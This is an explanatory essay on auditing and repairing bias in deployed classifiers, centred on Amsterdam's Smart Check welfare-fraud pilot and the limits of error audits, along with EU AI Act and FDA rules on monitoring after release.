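The table applies this formula to 1,000 invented cases.

| Nationality and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
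| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases are labeled "worth investigating". After weighting, the share is 50% in both groups, so the classifier is less likely to learn to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. The method removes the difference whether it came from biased caseworkers or from real differences in the applications.

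By the city's measure it worked, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests the classifier was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the classifier treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

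Lighthouse Reports found two drawbacks. The first was a much larger gap between the false discovery rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, with the Dutch rate already higher to begin with. If the share of non-Dutch applicants who are wrongly flagged falls from 17.68% to 13.70% and the number of correct flags stays the same, their false discovery rate falls from 33% to 28%, while the Dutch rate remains at about 40%.

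Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in calling such tradeoffs mathematically guaranteed. If a classifier flags the same share of two groups, and the same share of those flags are wrong, then it wrongly flags the same share of each group. If one group has a smaller share of honest members, each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged. So all three measures can be equal for such groups only if no one is wrongly flagged. A more accurate classifier could still narrow several gaps at once.

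The reweighting also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Among applicants who did not need investigating, full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged before the reweighting. A city spokesperson later told the journalists that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted classifier on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and its flags could lead to real investigations, though according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot started in April. When the classifier flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

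The pattern of wrongful flags changed again.

| Process | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original classifier, first trial | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted classifier, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted classifier, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The number of investigations rose, although the classifier was supposed to reduce it. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations were about as likely to find a real problem as they had been under the caseworkers. It concludes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the classifier was both biased and ineffective.

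The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the classifier appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if the city opened more investigations and the same share of them found a problem, more people were investigated without cause. The evaluation may have measured false positives as a share of flagged people and found a small improvement, but that would not mean fewer people were investigated without cause.

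The sources also disagree about whether the city had anything to compare the classifier with. The Pulitzer Center story says that a human reviewed the same applications, at least at the start. Lighthouse Reports says that the classifier fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

### Why the results changed

Investigations probably increased because the classifier had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, which likely made its scores far too high for ordinary applications.

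Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of real applications are worth investigating, and the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the true share, but the correction would be large for any similar figure.

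The pilot data support this explanation, since wrongful flags had become much more common relative to missed cases. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. We see several possibilities.

The first trial used applications from 2021 and early 2022, during the pandemic, and the people applying in 2023 may have differed in ways that affected their scores. Weights that balanced the first set could then have overcorrected in the second. But the city reweighted by nationality, not by sex, and the gap between men and women reversed too. This suggests that overcorrection does not fully explain the reversals, although the result for parents shows that reweighting by one trait can affect groups defined by another.

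The labels may also have changed. Experts in the first trial re-checked old applications, and their decisions had no consequences, while staff in the pilot were handling live cases and may have applied different standards. The pilot's bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own, which may reflect this change or may be a coincidence.

The gap could also be due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a relative gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

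The available data can't distinguish these explanations. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals. The totals were broken down by sex, three age cut-offs, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. Without individual scores, nobody outside the city can check whether the reversal would have persisted at a higher threshold.

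Running the original classifier on the pilot applications would help isolate the effect of the reweighting. If the original classifier also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, the reweighting could not be the cause. But investigators mainly checked applications that the reweighted version had flagged, so many applications that only the original would have flagged have no reliable label.

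The totals also have problems. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its division of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted classifier also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though both sets led to the same conclusions. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

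### A test of repair more than discovery

Amsterdam's handbook tells developers to begin a bias analysis by imagining which groups the system might harm. The city then compared error rates for the groups on its list, but did not search the classifier's errors for unknown groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used an unsupervised tool, which looks for groups without a list, on a Dutch risk-profiling system.

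The case is therefore good evidence that a trial on real applications can expose a bias before it harms anyone, and that a repair that works on one set of cases can fail on the next. But it provides no evidence about whether reading the wrongly flagged applications would have revealed a group that nobody had considered. Journalists found the gap for parents by adding parenthood to the list of traits, not by looking for patterns in the errors.

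Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose each of the four groups below has 100 applicants.

| Wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 20 | 10 | 30 of 200 |
| Non-Dutch | 10 | 20 | 30 of 200 |
| Total | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 60 of 400 |

The classifier could look fair by sex and by nationality and still wrongly flag non-Dutch women twice as often as non-Dutch men. We can't tell from the eight groupings the city shared whether this happened, because each covers only one trait.

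A search for smaller groups would also have needed more cases. Among 1,600 applications, a group that makes up 2% of applicants has about 32 members, slightly fewer than the 37 needed in the earlier example to confirm an error rate of 30% against 4.5% for everyone else.

Some useful warnings came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council objected to the use of year of birth, and the developers removed that variable. In March 2022, the council still called for an end to the project, arguing that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

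### The decision to stop

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Earlier that month, De Zwart had advised the city to stop, arguing that the city had not shown the system to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council agreed to the decision the following April.

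Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the classifier did not discriminate. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city stopped after one repair, so it never found out whether a higher threshold or a second correction would have worked. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

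Stopping also meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions, the city's own analysis had found, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, objected that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times as of June 2025.

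## Failures the loop cannot see

Amsterdam could test Smart Check only on people who had applied for welfare, and only against judgements made by its own staff. Most organisations that run the loop are similarly limited to finding errors they can recognise in the cases they receive, so other failures stay hidden however many rounds they run.

### People who never appear in the data

Some people who are entitled to welfare never apply. They may lack the documents, distrust the city or not know that the benefit exists. Others start to apply but give up, for example at an online form that requires a digital ID. The classifier never processes any of these people, so it makes no errors on them to inspect.

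The audit lottery described earlier doesn't help, because someone who never applied has no chance of being drawn.

Partial absence can be more misleading, because the classifier then seems to work well for the group. Suppose 1,000 members of a group are entitled to welfare, but only the 100 with the simplest finances apply. The classifier gets five of them wrong, which matches its overall error rate of 5%. If it would get 30% of the other 900 wrong, its error rate for the whole group would be 27.5%. Even an auditor who suspected this group and measured its error rate separately would find nothing wrong.

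Globus-Harris and colleagues call this kind of problem the primary limitation of their bias bounties. A model may appear to perform well on every group, they write, only because "we have failed to sample representative members of that group". People may also be unable to improve the model for some group only because the developers never recorded the features that would have helped. Held-out cases can't expose either problem, because they come from the same incomplete data. Globus-Harris and colleagues say it is an open problem how to check proposals that rely on new data.

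A classifier can also appear to improve because it has driven away the people it wrongly flagged. In the running example, it wrongly flags 15 of the hidden group's 200 members. Suppose those 15 find the investigation so unpleasant that they don't reapply the next year, while the other 185 reapply with the same details. The unchanged classifier now wrongly flags nobody in the group, and this would count as progress in a second round of the loop.

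The best remedy is to compare applicants with an outside count of the people entitled to apply. If a survey or population register suggests that a group makes up 2% of the people entitled to a benefit, but only 0.5% of applicants belong to it, the city has a reason to find out why, even if the group's measured error rate is low. It can look for members of the group outside its own records and test the classifier on them. This works only for traits that the outside source also records.

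### Labels that share the classifier's prejudice

The loop records an error when the classifier disagrees with the label. If the people who supplied the labels were prejudiced and the classifier has learned the same prejudice, its predictions match their labels and no error appears.

Suppose a city uses its caseworkers' past decisions as true labels. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 100 applications in each group contain a real problem. The caseworkers judge group A correctly. In group B, they flag the 100 real problems but also flag 200 honest applicants because those applicants' incomes vary from month to month. The classifier learns to copy the caseworkers exactly.

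| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a real problem | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled "worth investigating" | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 100 | 300 |
| Measured error rate | 0% | 0% |
| Honest applicants flagged | 0 of 900 | 200 of 900 |
| Real error rate | 0% | 20% |

The classifier has perfect measured accuracy on both groups, so an error audit has no errors to inspect, even though more than a fifth of the honest people in group B face a needless investigation.

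The loop can even make this worse. A better classifier might flag only the 100 applications in group B that have a real problem. Scored against the caseworkers' labels, it would get 200 of the group's 1,000 cases wrong. An auditor would conclude that it fails group B, collect more cases from the group with the same kind of labels, and retrain it until it reproduced the caseworkers' prejudice.

A blind re-check of the labels would expose the mislabelling quickly. If experts re-examined 30 random cases from group B labelled "worth investigating", without seeing the original decision or anything that revealed the group, they would find no real problem in about 20 of them. In group A, they would find a problem in every case with that label. The re-check has to include cases where the classifier and the label agree, because an error audit skips them.

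Re-checking works less well when the experts share the prejudice, or when there is no fact to check a label against, as with "suitable for the job". Replacing judgements with recorded outcomes can help, but what gets recorded depends on how hard investigators look. Suppose 10% of applicants in each group have made a small mistake, and investigators examine the bank records of 90% of group B and 30% of group A. They will record real mistakes for 9% of group B and 3% of group A, so every one of those labels will be correct even though the groups have the same mistake rate.

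Another approach is to build an assumption about the prejudice into training, for example by requiring the classifier to flag equal shares of both groups. Such rules usually reduce accuracy somewhat, but Globus-Harris and colleagues cite two papers showing that they can raise accuracy on representative test data if some bias has corrupted the training data. The gain depends on the assumption being right. If group B really did have more problem applications, requiring equal shares would introduce new errors, and the city could not tell from its labels whether this was the case.

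### Equal accuracy and unequal burdens

Even with correct labels, an error rate gives all mistakes equal weight, so two groups can have the same accuracy when one gets mostly false positives and the other mostly false negatives.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications that need investigating | 100 | 100 |
| False negatives | 90 | 10 |
| False positives | 10 | 90 |
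| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Applicants investigated | 20 | 180 |
| Honest applicants wrongly investigated | 1.1% | 10% |

Honest members of group B are nine times as likely to face an investigation as honest members of group A. A search that ranks groups by error rate would flag neither group. Smart Check's original version had a milder form of this problem. Its error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were almost equal, but its false positive rates for the two groups were very different.

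This failure is the easiest to repair because the evidence is already in the data. An auditor who examines false positives separately will find that 90 of the 100 wrongful flags were given to members of group B, which makes up only half of the applicants.

Separating the errors doesn't help if the same mistake does more damage to one group than to another. Suppose the city stops payments for four weeks during an investigation and wrongly investigates 5% of honest applicants in every group. Applicants with savings can wait, but those without may miss the rent. The classifier is equally accurate for both groups, so only someone who knows what happens after an applicant is flagged can tell which group is worse off.

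Correct outputs can also burden people. Caseworkers might use an accurate fraud classifier to pursue small overpayments in one district, while nobody builds a classifier to find people who receive too little. Microsoft cited the risk of misuse when it stopped offering gender detection to new customers, and higher accuracy would not remove that risk.

The goal of equal error rates also conflicts with the goal of low ones. Globus-Harris and colleagues try to make each group's error rate as low as possible without requiring the rates to match. They argue that this leaves no group with a higher error rate than it would have if the rates had to be equal. But a group at its lowest achievable error rate may still have a much higher rate than everyone else. The loop can't lower that rate any further, so the city has to decide whether to use the classifier on that group at all.

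An organisation can address part of this before the trial by listing the consequences of each kind of output and estimating how much they would harm different people. People will disagree about the estimates, and those who live with the consequences are better placed than the developers to judge the harm.

### Too many groups to search

Even if everyone is present, the labels are right and the city has chosen a sensible measure, finding the worst group can take too much computation. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of 30 yes-or-no traits, there are about 206 trillion possible groups. A program that checked a million per second would need more than six years to check them all.

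In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this. They proved that auditing a family of groups is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, a program receives a family of rules and must find one that predicts an outcome well, even if none is perfect. The weak version only requires a rule that beats a constant guess.

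A small example shows the connection. Suppose a classifier flags half of 1,000 applicants. It flags 80 of the 100 people in one group and 420 of the other 900. Now use membership of the group to predict the classifier's output, guessing "flagged" for members and "not flagged" for everyone else. The guess is right for 80 members and 480 others, or 56% of applicants, whereas guessing the same answer for everyone would be right for 50%. In general, when the classifier flags half of all cases,

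accuracy of the guess = 50% + 2 × group's share of cases × (share of the group flagged − 50%)

Finding a group that the classifier flags unusually often is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the flags. The same is true for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people who did not need investigating.

Auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, which computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve in every case, even for quite simple families of rules. Kearns and colleagues therefore conclude that auditing is computationally hard in the worst case for almost every family of groups. This difficulty would remain even if small groups had plenty of labelled cases.

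A classifier might do badly on people who have an odd number of ten particular traits, out of 30 recorded. If the traits are independent and each is present in half the population, every group defined by fewer than ten traits has the same error rate as the whole population. A search that starts with broad groups and narrows down would then have no evidence about which groups to narrow. Even an auditor who knew that exactly ten traits mattered would have about 30 million sets of ten to try.

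Real failures rarely seem to be this well hidden. In Gender Shades, error rates were above average for women and for darker-skinned people, so a step-by-step search would have led to darker-skinned women. Ha's guided search also relies on groups with shared traits having similar results. Ha tested it on the census data described earlier and on models that predict hourly bike rentals. For the bike-rental models, it found the worst combination of season, weather, hour and working day after 50 to 70 group evaluations.

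Kearns and colleagues likewise note that many programs solve "hard" agnostic learning problems on real data. Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, those programs can also audit classifiers. They can't guarantee that no failing group exists, though, since a program that finds none may have been run on one of the hard cases.

An auditor can get a narrower guarantee by checking every group in a smaller family. With 30 yes-or-no traits, 34,280 groups are defined by three traits or fewer, and an ordinary computer can check them all in seconds. The auditor can then say exactly which groups the search covered, though the results still need the usual correction for testing so many groups.

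### People wronged during the trial

A live trial reveals a failing group through the errors the classifier makes on its members. In the running example, the classifier makes 60 errors on the hidden group before the trial ends, and 15 of the people affected face undeserved investigations. They benefit little from what the city learns, because the repair mainly protects later applicants.

The argument for treating a trial as research on human subjects is that the city exposes people to an unproven procedure to produce knowledge, and most of the risk falls on the group the trial is meant to find. Medical research of this kind normally requires review by an independent committee, informed consent or a good reason to do without it, and a plan for stopping if the harm is too great. Welfare applicants have a particular claim to such protection because they can't easily go elsewhere.

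The counterargument is that releasing the classifier without a trial is worse. A city with 50,000 applications a year would make about 300 errors a year on the hidden group, including 75 wrongful flags, and nobody would be looking for a pattern. Calling this "operation" instead of "research" does not reduce the harm to the people affected. Organisations also have a reason to skip the trial if trials require consent and a committee while ordinary use requires neither.

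That argument is strong only if the organisation would otherwise release the classifier. It could instead keep its existing process, as Amsterdam eventually did. That process may also be biased, but an organisation that hasn't examined the errors its existing process makes can't claim that a trial would do less harm.

A silent trial avoids most of the conflict, because nobody acts on the outputs. But in medicine, it means staff don't see warnings that might have helped a patient. In the intensive-care trial described earlier, the silent system flagged far more emergencies in advance than the hospital's existing tool. However, those children received the care they would have had anyway, and before the trial nobody knew how far to trust the warnings.

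If a live trial is necessary, the city can run it in batches and read the errors after each one. If experts re-check every file in the first 2,000 applications, they should find about 100 errors, 12 of them from the hidden group, which is enough to raise a suspicion. By then the city has wrongly flagged about three members of the group instead of 15. It can also withhold any penalty until a person has confirmed the finding, and compensate people for wrongful investigations.

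European law now treats some trials much like research. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, allows developers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, under a testing plan. A July 2026 amendment extended such testing to more kinds of product. Outside law enforcement, the Act generally requires that the people in the test give informed consent and that someone can reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

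Asking for consent protects participants but makes the search less likely to find a group the classifier fails. If 60% of other applicants agree to take part and only 20% of the hidden group do, the group's share falls from 2% of applicants to 0.7% of the trial. The people most worried about the classifier may be the most likely to refuse, and the trial would then miss the failure they feared.

### Somebody has to look, and be willing to act

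The operator decides whether to carry out each step of the loop, how many true labels to buy, which errors to read, how large a gap to tolerate and whether to retrain. Each of these choices can make an unwelcome finding less likely without anyone falsifying a result. For example, a company that labels only 20 members of a group can usually report that it found no significant difference.

Inspection is also easy to do badly. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questioned at a November 2026 conference how much protection a nominal human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that a classifier has read, but the clinician may only glance at it, so the hospital must also audit its reviewers to learn how often they catch serious errors.

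Schabacker wanted hospitals to settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management notes that this involves decisions to override a single output, to suspend the tool across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again. An auditor who confirms that a classifier fails a group can do little if nobody has the authority to make any of these decisions, or if the manager whose budget depends on the tool makes them all.

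An operator can commit itself in advance by publishing the groups and gaps it will test for, the number of labels it will collect, and the result that would make it suspend the classifier. Others can then see if it fails to act, which is useful mainly where a council, a regulator or the press is paying attention.

### What the law requires after release

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. They must use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan, and the July 2026 amendment gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the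 plan, including a template.

The amendment also postponed most of the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. The table combines the amended text with the earlier dates from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| What happens | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules begin for high-risk uses such as employment and access to essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
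| Rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities still have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The rules don't apply to other older systems unless their design changes significantly after the relevant start date.

It is less clear when the monitoring duty itself begins. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists it as applicable from 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. The amendment supports that reading because it doesn't name Article 72 among the postponed provisions. But it postpones the requirements that providers must check their systems against, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

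Even then, Article 72 won't require providers to search their errors for unknown groups. A provider could report overall accuracy every month and miss a group the classifier fails, unless the Commission's template requires more. Providers may also lack the true labels, since it is often the hospital or city using the classifier that learns the outcome of each case.

The amendment makes one part of the loop easier by letting organisations, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this permission now extends beyond high-risk systems, but that the new provision for those other systems does not require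 organisations to look for bias.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended lifelong monitoring in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft advises that "in general, manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The draft is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the FDA put finishing it among its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) had also asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

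Some manufacturers would prefer no new system. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes their argument that existing rules already cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and surveillance after sale. Those rules can catch a device that fails conspicuously, but they are poorly suited to finding a group that the device fails, because complaints have the same weaknesses as the user reports discussed earlier.

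Another US rule could slow retraining in every round of the loop, because changes to an approved device generally require a new submission to the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can instead describe planned changes beforehand in a "predetermined change control plan" and then make them without a further submission if the device remains safe and effective. The plan may not cover a repair for a group that nobody foresaw.

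The FDA is also paying for independent monitoring. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are on the market. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, and hospitals can join until March 2027. Data from several hospitals could reveal failures in groups too small for any one hospital to study, if the hospitals record true labels and the relevant traits in the same way.

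### Outside auditors, affected people and tests before release

Outside auditors can examine a classifier even when its operator is reluctant to. They can also question the labels and the choice of measure, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. Globus-Harris and colleagues count such audits among the strongest forces for change where regulation is weak. They also call the relationship between auditors and developers somewhat adversarial, because auditors often work privately and publish without consulting the developer, who then tries to fix the problem alone.

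Twitter tried a more cooperative version in 2021, when it invited outsiders to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. They submitted written findings, which human judges assessed. Unlike the automated bounties, an open contest like this can cover harms that no error rate measures. It also took a lot of work for a one-week event.

Outsiders need access to a classifier to test it, and few classifiers have a public interface like the ones Buolamwini and Gebru tested. The EU's new permission to process sensitive data doesn't help outsiders much, since organisations that use it may not pass the data to other parties. Journalists will still have to ask the operator to run their tests. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law are better placed, because the amended Act lets them request documentation from the authority that supervises the system. That authority must obtain the documentation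 from the provider or user if necessary.

People affected by a classifier know things that neither the operator nor an auditor can find in the data. They know who gave up on the application form, how a four-week delay affects applicants, and which official labels their neighbours would dispute. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected to processing everyone's data, and no improvement in accuracy would have answered that objection. The city needs to involve such groups before it chooses its labels and measures, because these are harder to change later.

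Staff who work with a classifier can report its mistakes too. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its network for reporting problems in patient care to cover errors involving AI, and Schabacker said in November that reports had begun to arrive. These reports go to an organisation other than the manufacturer, so they are harder to ignore, but they can't show how common a problem is.

Testing before release most directly addresses the problem of absent people because the testers choose whom to include, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their parliamentary portraits. Testing on volunteers or stored cases can also reveal a failure before it affects anyone's benefits or treatment. Schabacker advises hospitals to ask suppliers whose data they used and to find out whether other users have similar patients.

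Tests before release cover only the groups and conditions that somebody thought of. The Toronto kidney classifier did well on stored images but failed its first silent trial. Such tests can make a trial safer and shorter, but an organisation still has to run one.
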